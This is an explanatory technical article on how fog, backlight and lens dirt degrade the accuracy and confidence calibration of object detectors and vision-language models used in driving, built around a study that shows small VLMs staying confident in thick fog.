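# How fog, backlight and lens dirt affect the confidence of vision models in driving

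## Confidence in a vision model and how to test it

In cars with driver assistance or automated driving, neural networks use each camera frame to identify, for example, the position of the van ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb or the colour of a traffic light. Each network gives every output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the rest of the system treats as the probability that the output is correct. A car might brake for a pedestrian scored at 0.9 but not for one scored at 0.2, so an error in the score can do as much harm as an error in the output itself.

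Fog, backlight and soiling all tend to make a vision model less accurate. Backlight is a strong light behind the scene, such as a low sun, shining towards the camera. Soiling is mud, dust, water or ice on the lens or on the glass in front of it. Their effect on the model's confidence is harder to predict. If the confidence score drops along with accuracy, the car can slow down or hand control back to the driver. But if the score stays high, the car can't use it to tell a ruined frame from a good one. How the score changes depends partly on how the model produces it, which differs between object detectors and vision-language models.

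### From a camera frame to a scored box

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a score. Suppose the frame shows a cyclist some way ahead. The original YOLO detector, from *You Only Look Once* (2015), divides the frame into a grid, and every cell of the grid predicts a few boxes along with probabilities for the classes. The score of a box is a product:

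score = Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. On the road there is no true box to compare with, so the network predicts a single number that combines the IoU with the probability that the box contains an object. The score is this number multiplied by the class probability. If the box gets 0.6 and "cyclist" gets 0.9, the score is 0.54. A low score can therefore mean that the class is uncertain, that the presence of an object is uncertain, or only that the box fits loosely.

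Newer detectors such as YOLOv8 take the confidence score from the class branch. *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) notes that YOLOv8 has no separate branch for whether an object exists. According to *SOD-YOLOv8* (2024), which adapts the detector to traffic scenes, the class branch is trained with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. So the scores for car, bus and cyclist need not add up to 1, and all of them can be near 0.

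Faster R-CNN and DETR, two other widely used designs, do make the probabilities add up to 1. Each produces a raw number zᵢ, called a logit, for every class i and passes the logits through the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) explains that the list of classes includes an extra one for background, which covers regions that hold no object. Many predictions fall into this class, because DETR makes exactly 100 predictions per image however empty the street is, and the Faster R-CNN version that the paper examines starts from 1,000.

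Most of these predictions never reach the rest of the car. The system keeps a box only if its score is at least some threshold θ, and many detectors also delete boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one. Raising θ reduces false alarms (boxes with nothing in them or with the wrong class) but increases misses (real objects left without a correct box). *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of YOLO models with a general segmentation model, describes one way to choose θ, which is to try a range of values on validation images and fix the one with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of the share of kept detections that are right and the share of real objects found).

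With a fixed threshold, a modest change in the score can cause a large change in behaviour. At θ = 0.5, the planning software receives the cyclist detection scored at 0.54. If fog lowers the score to 0.45, the software receives no detection of the cyclist, not even one marked as uncertain.

### Two ways to read confidence from a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It generates the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step a softmax spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Confidence read from these probabilities is internal confidence, and researchers compute it in more than one way. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, posed multiple-choice questions, arranged the prompt so that the first token had to be the answer, rescaled the probabilities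 of the options to add up to 1 and took the largest. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averaged over all T tokens of the answer:

c = (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image, question)

Averaging token probabilities suits answers longer than one letter, but it can hide low confidence in the word that matters. If the tokens in "a red truck" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, the mean is 0.83, well above the 0.50 for "truck".

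The alternative is to ask the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which software then divides by 100. The model generates this number as text, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the token probabilities. Ferdous tested this method outside driving, on 100 photographs of food, both clean and under 18 combinations of degradation and severity. The mean stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number in only one of five pilot attempts.

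### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of outputs that are correct: of all outputs scored near 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort N outputs into bins of similar confidence, ten bins of width 0.1 for instance. For bin k, which holds nₖ outputs, let confₖ be the mean confidence and accₖ the share correct. Then

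ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and changes with the choice of bins, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add that ECE is unstable on small test sets, which matters for fog and dirt because their test sets are often small.

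The Brier score needs no bins. In its full form it compares the whole vector of class probabilities with the right answer; for a single confidence cᵢ, with yᵢ = 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, it reduces to

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that true probabilities give the best expected score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model that returns the overall base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated, yet its output gives no information about any particular input.

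What such a model lacks is the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC for error detection measures that. Draw one correct output and one wrong output at random, with confidences c⁺ and c⁻:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

A value of 1 means that every correct output outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Now take a model that attaches 0.9 to every answer. In clear weather 90 of 100 answers are right; in dense fog 25 are.

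| | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on every answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 25 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| AUROC for error detection | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All 100 answers fall into one bin, so ECE is the gap between 0.9 and the accuracy. On a clear day accuracy is also 0.9 and ECE is zero, even though the confidence carries no information about which answers are correct. AUROC reveals this problem because every comparison is a tie, but it doesn't reveal the loss of calibration in fog, where it stays the same. The Brier score reflects both faults. Ovadia and colleagues decompose it as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, which in fog gives 0.1875 − 0 + 0.4225 = 0.61. Uncertainty is the variance of outcomes at 25% accuracy, resolution is zero because the confidence never varies, and reliability is the squared calibration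 gap. Replacing the constant 0.9 with 0.25 in fog would return ECE to 0, but AUROC would remain 0.5, and the confidence scores still couldn't be used to identify the 25 correct answers.

When Ferdous severely darkened the food photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B answered only 22% correctly, but its mean stated confidence was 0.87, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.650. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was still 0.93. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.96 for internal confidence from the same answers. The AUROC values for clean images, 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence, deserve less weight because the model got only one of 100 answers wrong.

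To test a detector's confidence, the tester must also decide which detections count as correct. A common rule requires the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared images, describes detector confidence as entangled with the quality of the box and the large excess of background, so a calibration gap may have little to do with recognising the object. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) relays a critique by Kuzucu and colleagues that the standard detector measures neglect missed objects, which is a more serious problem for driving. A detector's calibration result therefore means little without its miss rate. If a detector on a foggy street with 20 cars keeps only four boxes, all correct and each at 0.95 confidence, its ECE is an excellent 0.05, but it misses 80% of the cars.

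### Why the score can stay high when the evidence is gone

The softmax does not guarantee that a model looking at grey fog will report low confidence. It divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes and depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the output unchanged. The output is therefore the same whether the evidence is equally weak or equally strong for every class. With four classes, the top probability cannot fall below 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only if all four logits are equal. If one logit is 2 higher than the other three, which are tied, its class already gets a probability of 0.71, and a small leftover bias in the network is enough to create a difference.

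When a detector has less evidence for "cyclist", it can lower that score without raising the score of another object. Softmax detectors can move the probability to the background class, and YOLOv8 can lower the scores of all classes. This is an advantage, but it means that detectors tend to miss the object when evidence is lost. A VLM that has to choose among four named objects has no such option, so it is more likely to give a confident wrong answer.

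Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets. Training moves a model's confidence scores towards the right values for the images in the dataset, so when few of those images show fog, it does almost nothing to correct the scores in fog.

VLMs can also answer from priors, meaning what is usually true in such scenes or what the wording of the question suggests. To test for this, Fauzan and Surya asked five open VLMs of 2 to 5 billion parameters which of four objects was inside a red box on everyday photographs, not driving footage, then repeated the questions with each photograph replaced by uniform grey. Accuracy fell to between 0.24 and 0.30, compared with 0.25 for guessing, but mean internal confidence for four of the models was still 0.69 to 0.84. The fifth, SmolVLM2,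 averaged 0.38, but its confidence was low on clear images too. On a yes-or-no version of the task, the models answered "No" to almost every question about the grey image, and for three of the five the internal confidence in that "No" rounded to 1.00. Fauzan and Surya also summarise DriveBench, a test of 12 VLMs on driving questions, in which the models often answered from general knowledge or cues in the text, especially when the image was degraded or missing.

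When Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option stating that the image was too unclear to decide, the five models chose it for 85% to 100% of the grey images. On the yes-or-no task, four of the five hardly ever chose the "too unclear" option. The list of permitted answers therefore explains only part of the false confidence. These models are small by current standards, and the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

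### Lost information and unfamiliar input

A model can be wrong about a bad frame because the information is missing from the image, or because it is present in a form the model has not learned to interpret. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) uses the standard terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observation, which more training data cannot remove, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right model and can be removed with enough data. According to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a colour camera at night should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and an object absent from the training set should produce high epistemic uncertainty.

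Fog, backlight and lens dirt each remove information from the image and make some of what remains unfamiliar to the model, in proportions that vary across a single frame. Fog reduces contrast more the farther away an object is. A car far beyond the visibility range leaves no usable trace in the pixels. A nearer car is still visible but paler than the cars in a clear-weather training set, a mismatch that foggy training images can reduce. Backlight destroys detail by turning some pixels pure white and leaving others nearly black, while the streaks and silhouettes it creates are mainly unfamiliar. Opaque mud hides everything behind it. A water drop bends and blurs the scene, so some information survives in a form that may be absent from the model's training data.

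More training images help a vision model with unfamiliar input, but not when mud covers part of the lens. The options then are to clean the lens, use another sensor or slow down.

Can a model report the two separately? Kendall and Gal built one that does so in principle. For a quantity such as the distance to each pixel, their network outputs both an estimate ŷ and a noise variance σ̂². They run it T times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and add two terms:

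Var(y) ≈ [(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²] + (1/T) Σₜ σ̂ₜ²

The bracket measures how much the runs disagree, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average predicted noise, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal warn that the noise term alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. The network learns to predict noise from the same training images, so if few of them show fog, it learns little about how noisy fog is. They add that a classifier's ordinary normalised scores do not necessarily capture model uncertainty either.

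In practice, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found them so highly correlated that no existing approach separated them. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimates from 17 methods with known true values. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest, but the test used 13 tabular datasets with artificial targets and no images. The paper also notes that the field has no universally accepted definition of the two terms. The distinction is useful for reasoning about a foggy or muddy frame, but it can't yet be read reliably from a model's output.

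### Recalibration, and what happens to it under shift

The simplest way to correct poorly calibrated confidence is to adjust the network's scores after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T, so that p = softmax(z/T), and chooses T to maximize the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out set. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the top class stays the same. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the non-decreasing curve from raw score to observed accuracy that has the smallest squared error, and it does not need bins, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In their critique, Kuzucu and colleagues report that isotonic regression outperformed a more elaborate method for detectors, Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training, by more than 7 points on a detection version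 of ECE. The corrections from both temperature scaling and isotonic regression depend entirely on the images used to fit them.

Ovadia and colleagues examined that dependence in a 2019 study, the standard reference on uncertainty under dataset shift, which occurs when a model is given data unlike its training data. They trained image classifiers and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set (16 types of distortion at five intensities each), and ran similar experiments on text and advertising clicks. As the shift grew, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse with every method. Temperature scaling gave low ECE on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best as the shift grew, and five networks were enough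 for most of the benefit.

Later work confirmed the failure of recalibration and found a case where it makes calibration worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images left ECE almost unchanged on heavily clouded ones, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ferdous fitted T = 0.50 on clean food photographs, which cut ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe darkness from 0.650 to 0.756. The model was slightly underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. It also raised confidence on dark images, where confidence was already far too high.

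*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) complicates the 2019 results. It found that recent image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary images, where older ones were overconfident. Distortion still raises confidence relative to accuracy, but in the newer models this first offsets the underconfidence, so expected calibration error (ECE) falls as the image gets worse. Recalibrating on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset this rise. For the newer model EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The pattern did not fully carry over to the four medical image sets in the same study, so it may not hold for road scenes.

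Roschewitz and colleagues looked for ways to improve calibration under shift by training 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, though none of the tasks involved driving. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, mixing a small number of unrelated images into the calibration set helped most. Better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on ordinary images. For a car, that would mean less reliable scores on clear days, which make up most of its driving.

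## Fog measured in metres of visibility

The 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues graded each distortion in five steps of intensity. These steps have no physical unit, so an engineer can't match a result at step 3 to a foggy morning on a particular road. Fog can be measured by its visibility range in metres, so the engineer can calculate how visible an object at a given distance will be in the image.

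### How distance turns into lost contrast

Fog weakens the light travelling from an object to the camera, and it also scatters daylight into the camera's line of sight. Meteorologists call this added light airlight. A thin slice of fog of thickness dz removes a fraction β dz of the light passing through it, where β, the attenuation coefficient, is larger for thicker fog. The slice also adds airlight of βA dz, where A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through. The brightness I of a pixel therefore changes with distance z as

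dI/dz = β(A − I)

At zero distance I equals J, the object's brightness in clear air, and the solution is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βz)

Each pixel is a weighted average of the object and the fog. The weight t, called the transmission, is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A)t, so the contrast between an object and the fog around it shrinks by the factor t. Koschmieder published this relationship in 1924. According to WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, it holds when the light is uniform along the whole path and the scattering doesn't depend on compass direction. The visibility range V is the distance at which a black object's contrast has fallen to 2%. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.02 gives

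V = ln(50)/β = 3.912/β

and therefore

t = exp(−3.912 z/V) = 0.02^(z/V)

In fog, the share of contrast an object keeps depends only on its distance divided by the visibility range. An object at half the visibility range keeps 14% of its contrast, and one at the full range keeps 2%.

The 2% threshold is a convention. WMO lists proposed thresholds from 0.77% to 20% and uses 5% for its own standard measure, the meteorological optical range, which is about 3/β. Some computer-vision work also uses 5%, including *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which added artificial fog to street scenes, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). Fog with β = 0.03 per metre has a visibility of 130 m at the 2% threshold and 100 m at the 5% threshold. The figures below use 2% unless otherwise stated.

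For an object 13.8 m away, the transmission is 0.42 at V = 62.5 m, 0.03 at 15.6 m and 0.001 at 7.8 m. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 whole-number levels. In bright fog (A = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a pure white object and a pure black one at this distance would differ by about 60 levels at V = 62.5 m and by four levels at 15.6 m. At 7.8 m they would differ by about a tenth of a level, and rounding removes nearly all trace of that difference.

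### Eight levels of fog on 1,000 photographs

Fauzan and Surya applied this formula in the main part of their October 2026 experiment, which also included the grey-image test described earlier. They took the 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, choosing only scenes with a vehicle or outdoor object so that fog would be plausible. A neural network, Depth Anything V2, estimated the distance to every pixel in each clear photograph. Software then added fog at eight visibility levels, starting at 250 m and halving each time to 1.95 m. The median scene depth was 13.8 m, the distance used in the example above. A parallel set of images simulated clear ocean water instead of fog.

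The target object in the red box filled between 3% and 50% of the image. The software drew the box after adding the fog, so the box stayed visible even when the fog hid the object. The models did the same two tasks as in the grey-image test. They had to identify the object from four options and answer a yes-or-no question, asked once with the true category and once with a false one.

In a pilot on 200 images, models scored only 0.11 to 0.16 on blank images, where guessing should give 0.25, a sign that the answer options were biasing the guesses. For the main run, Fauzan and Surya therefore picked wrong options so that each category appeared as a wrong answer about as often as it appeared as the right one.

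The five models were Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-2B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and Gemma-4-E2B. For lack of time, the experiment used only the first 600 images for Gemma and the first 400 for Qwen3-VL-4B. At every fog level, it recorded each model's answer, internal confidence and stated confidence. It also recorded whether the model abstained, using a separate prompt with one more option.

In addition to the grey images, a second control paired each question with a clear photograph of a different scene. Accuracy on the identification task was then 0.25 to 0.29, so the models couldn't find the answer from the wording and the position of the box alone. When their accuracy falls in fog, it is because the image contains less information.

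### Accuracy falls to chance and confidence stays high

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B on the identification task in fog. The last two columns give the share of questions on which it chose each version of the extra option.

| Visibility range (m) | Transmission at 13.8 m | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | "Too unclear" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
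| 250 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 125 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 62.5 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 31.3 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 15.6 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 7.8 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 3.9 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 1.95 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

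When visibility falls to 62.5 m, the model loses only two points of accuracy, although more than half the contrast is gone at the median depth of 13.8 m. At 7.8 m its accuracy is 38%, which is still above chance, probably because many targets were nearer than the median depth, which was measured over whole scenes rather than the boxed objects. Accuracy falls to chance at 3.9 m.

Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence falls from 1.00 to about 0.8 as the fog thickens, then levels off. At 1.95 m visibility, its confidence is 0.81 and its accuracy is 0.25, which gives an ECE of 0.56. Gemma and the larger Qwen model behave similarly, with confidence of 0.79 and 0.84 in the thickest fog, while InternVL's confidence falls to 0.68. Accuracy for these three models is then between 0.24 and 0.31.

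As fog thickens, internal confidence loses its calibration before it loses its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC for error detection is 0.98 at 62.5 m of visibility, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 1.95 m. At 15.6 m, a system could therefore still use internal confidence to separate many of the correct answers from the wrong ones, if its threshold was chosen for that fog. A threshold chosen in clear weather would fail. In Fauzan and Surya's pooled set of fog and underwater images with a visibility of 15.6 m or less, answers with an internal confidence of at least 0.9 were right 45% of the time for Qwen3-VL-2B, 46% for Gemma and 50% for InternVL.

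Stated confidence was even less useful on this task. Gemma's mean was 0.99 or 1.00 at every visibility level, and InternVL's rose slightly as the fog thickened, from 0.90 to 0.93. On 300 of the images, Fauzan and Surya told two models to "give a low number" if the image was too unclear. At 1.95 m visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B still averaged 0.96 with an accuracy of 0.22, and InternVL averaged 0.90 with an accuracy of 0.26.

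Only the larger Qwen model lowered its stated confidence much, from 0.95 to 0.61, while its internal confidence stayed at 0.84. One model isn't enough to show that size was the reason, and Fauzan and Surya don't claim that it was.

SmolVLM2 is the exception among the five models, because its internal confidence falls from 0.70 in clear images to 0.38 in the thickest fog as its accuracy falls. At 62.5 m, however, its mean confidence is only 0.70, although it is right 86% of the time. From 7.8 m downwards its confidence is above its accuracy (0.39 against 0.28), even though the paper describes it as under-confident throughout. On the yes-or-no task, its internal confidence stays between 0.72 and 0.79 while its accuracy drops from 0.81 to 0.50. The model never produced a readable stated confidence.

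### The blind-spot width

To compare models with one number, Fauzan and Surya measure how much thicker the fog must get before a warning signal reacts. They fixed the definition before running any model. For each signal they find the half-way value between its level on clear images and its floor, which is chance for accuracy and confidence and 1 for the abstention rate. V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy reaches its half-way value, and V_aware is the same for the warning signal. The blind-spot width is

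W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

W is zero if the signal and accuracy change together. A positive W means that the signal reacts too late, and W = 1 means that visibility has to fall by a further factor of ten before the signal reacts. A negative W means that the signal reacts before accuracy has dropped halfway.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the half-way accuracy is (0.99 + 0.25)/2 = 0.62. Accuracy is 0.74 at 15.6 m and 0.38 at 7.8 m, so 0.62 is a third of the way from the first value to the second. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives V_acc = 15.6 × 2^(−1/3) ≈ 12.4 m. The half-way internal confidence is (1.00 + 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.63, but confidence never falls below 0.80. We therefore know only that V_aware is less than 1.95 m, where the test ends, and that W ≥ log₁₀(12.4/1.95) ≈ 0.80.

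| Model | V_acc in fog (m) | W, internal confidence | W, stated confidence | W, "too unclear" | W, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.4 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 14.1 | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 13.3 | ≥ 0.83 | ≥ 0.83 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1 | ≥ 0.79 | ≥ 0.79 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 15.9 | 0.07 | no readable number | not meaningful | −0.10 |

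All five models reach the half-way point for accuracy at a visibility between 12.1 and 15.9 m. The smallest lower bound, 0.79, corresponds to a factor of 6.2 in visibility.

No amount of fog would bring the internal confidence of the four confident models down to their half-way values of about 0.62, because it stayed above them even on a uniform grey image, which is in effect the thickest fog possible. The bounds therefore understate the problem, since they suggest that internal confidence would fall far enough in thicker fog. For the same reason, the differences between the bounds mean little. InternVL has a larger bound than Qwen3-VL-2B only because its accuracy fails at a higher visibility. The measure can also miss a real drop. The stated confidence of the larger Qwen model fell to 0.61, just short of its half-way value of 0.60, so it is recorded as not crossing.

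W has one advantage over figures in metres. If the depth network doubled every distance, both visibilities would also double, and their ratio would stay the same.

### "Too unclear to decide" and "I don't know"

The extra option worked much better than either kind of confidence on the identification task. Its main wording was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 m, the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. When the option read "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 53% of the questions and the other three for 85% to 91%.

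For Qwen3-VL-2B, the change of wording moved the half-way point from about 14 m to about 8 m of visibility, well after accuracy had halved. Even on a fully grey image, this model chose "I don't know" only 45% of the time, against 85% for the longer option. SmolVLM2 picked "too unclear" for 96% of the clear images and "I don't know" for 48% of them, so "too unclear" is useless as a signal for this model.

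Fauzan and Surya conclude that, at least for Qwen3-VL-2B, the option has to name the right reason. A plausible explanation is that the options compete for the same probability. A grey picture supports "The image is too unclear" much as a picture of a bus supports "bus", but nothing in the picture matches "I don't know", which describes the model's own state. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Position can't account for the difference, because both versions came last in the list. The longer version also hints that the image may be bad, but a hint alone is probably not enough, since the request to give a low number for unclear images contained a similar hint and had no such effect.

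The better wording also leads to unnecessary abstentions. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 64% of the questions, although it got only 26% wrong without the extra option. So on at least 38% of the questions, it abstained when it would otherwise have answered correctly. In a car, each such abstention might mean slowing down or handing over to the driver without need.

On the yes-or-no task, the four confident models rarely answered "too unclear" or "I don't know" in fog, as on the grey images. Their use of "too unclear" peaked at 15%, for the larger Qwen model at 15.6 m, and their rate for "I don't know" rounded to zero throughout. This is probably because a model asked whether the object in the box is a bus can compare the grey patch with a bus, find no match and answer "No" with high confidence. At 1.95 m, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL and Gemma were right on at least 99% of the questions that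 named a false category and on at most 1% of those that named the true one, which averages to an overall accuracy of 0.50.

Fauzan and Surya therefore interpret the yes-or-no task as testing whether the model judges the object to be visible, and consider identification the better task for studying confidence. The yes-or-no result still matters for driving, because questions such as "Is that a pedestrian?" have the same form. If larger models share the bias, they would confidently answer "No" to that question when a pedestrian is in thick fog.

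One signal, InternVL's stated confidence, did follow accuracy on the yes-or-no task, falling from 0.94 to 0.40, although it had been useless for identification. None of the five models had a signal that followed accuracy on both tasks and, if it was meant to indicate doubt, also stayed low on clear images. The paper suggests estimating visibility separately and abstaining before the question reaches the VLM, but does not test this.

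### Why the usual fog benchmark missed the failure

Most robustness tests don't use a scale in metres for fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of distortion to ordinary photographs, each at five severities that later studies have widely copied. Its fog is a cloudy random pattern produced by the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw natural-looking textures.

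The software package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the code. For a pixel x, a cloud pattern N between 0 and 1, and an image whose brightest value is m, the foggy pixel is

x′ = (x + cN) × m/(m + c)

The constant c sets the severity. When m is close to 1, the original contrast is multiplied by 1/(1 + c). The formula does not include distance, so nearby and distant objects lose the same share of contrast.

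To express the severities in metres, Fauzan and Surya searched for the visibility range at which physical fog would leave each photograph with the same overall contrast. The last column gives identification accuracy for the four confident models.

| Severity | c | Contrast left, 1/(1 + c) | Equivalent visibility, median (m) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 110 | 0.96–0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 82 | 0.96–0.99 |
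| 3 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 67 | 0.96–0.98 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 65 | 0.96–0.98 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 55 | 0.94–0.97 |

Even at its highest severity, ImageNet-C fog leaves a quarter of the contrast at every distance. The models fail when a few per cent or less remains at the median depth. Reducing contrast to 3% would require a fog parameter c of about 32, more than ten times the largest value in the benchmark. Averaged over all models and both tasks, accuracy varied by 2.2 percentage points across the five ImageNet-C severities and by 55.4 points across the physical fog levels. Testing only on ImageNet-C fog would therefore give the impression that fog hardly affects these models.

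The metre values are rough. For a given severity, the equivalent visibility differed between photographs by a factor of 6 to 8, and it fell steadily from severity 1 to 5 in only 52% of them. The statistic Fauzan and Surya originally planned to use gave a higher visibility for severity 5 than for severity 1, because the cloud pattern itself adds contrast, so they replaced it afterwards. The accuracies don't depend on this conversion and are enough to show that the benchmark's fog isn't dense enough to cause the failure.

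The label "heavy" is loose even in datasets that state visibility in metres. In *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026), heavy fog means 300 to 500 m. The driving dataset *SynFog* (2024) has levels of 600, 300 and 150 m under the 5% rule. At the 150 m level, an object 14 m away keeps about 76% of its contrast and a car 200 m away keeps about 2%, so how severe a fog level is depends on the distance to the object.

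### From an object at 14 m to a car at 60 m

A half-way visibility of 12 to 16 m is relevant to driving, even though a driver who could see only 14 m would hardly be moving and *Classification of Images in Fog and Fog-Free Scenes for Use in Vehicles* places anything below 100 m in its densest category. The photographs mostly show things close to the camera, and transmission depends only on z/V. A car at 60 m when V = 60 m therefore loses as much contrast as one at 14 m when V = 14 m, with 2% left in both cases.

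The band of 12.1 to 15.9 m for a depth of 13.8 m scales up in this way to roughly 53 to 69 m for a car 60 m ahead. A driver at 100 km/h covers 60 m in just over two seconds. The 53 to 69 m range is inferred from the formula, as the experiment included no driving scenes.

The scaling also suggests that the loss of accuracy is unsurprising in itself, because it happens when the visibility range roughly equals the median depth of the scene. By convention, that range is also the distance at which a human observer loses sight of a black object. Fauzan and Surya tested no human participants, so nobody knows how people would do on the same images, though a person who could see only grey would be expected to say so.

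Object size limits the comparison. The experiment had no targets smaller than 3% of the image, and moving a car from 14 m to 60 m reduces its area in the image to about an eighteenth. WMO advises observers to judge visibility by objects at least 0.5° wide, because smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. A car at 60 m is well above that limit, but a pedestrian half a metre wide at that distance is slightly below it. A VLM that receives a downscaled image, here at most 448 × 448 pixels or the equivalent, may well fail to detect small objects before the fog hides them. The estimate of 53 to 69 m is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

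The assumed target depth of 13.8 m adds to the uncertainty. A constant error in the depth network's scale would cancel out of z/V, but an error in this assumed depth would not. If the boxed objects were typically 7 m away, the models were failing when the visibility range was about twice the object's distance. At that ratio, they would fail on a car 60 m away when visibility was around 120 m.

Real fog is also less uniform than the formula assumes. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* calls uniformity a strong assumption, but considers the resulting images good stand-ins for real fog if the depth is accurate. *SynFog* points out that errors in the depth map can leave holes and sudden jumps in the simulated fog. The formula also omits the blur that fog causes by scattering light slightly off its path.

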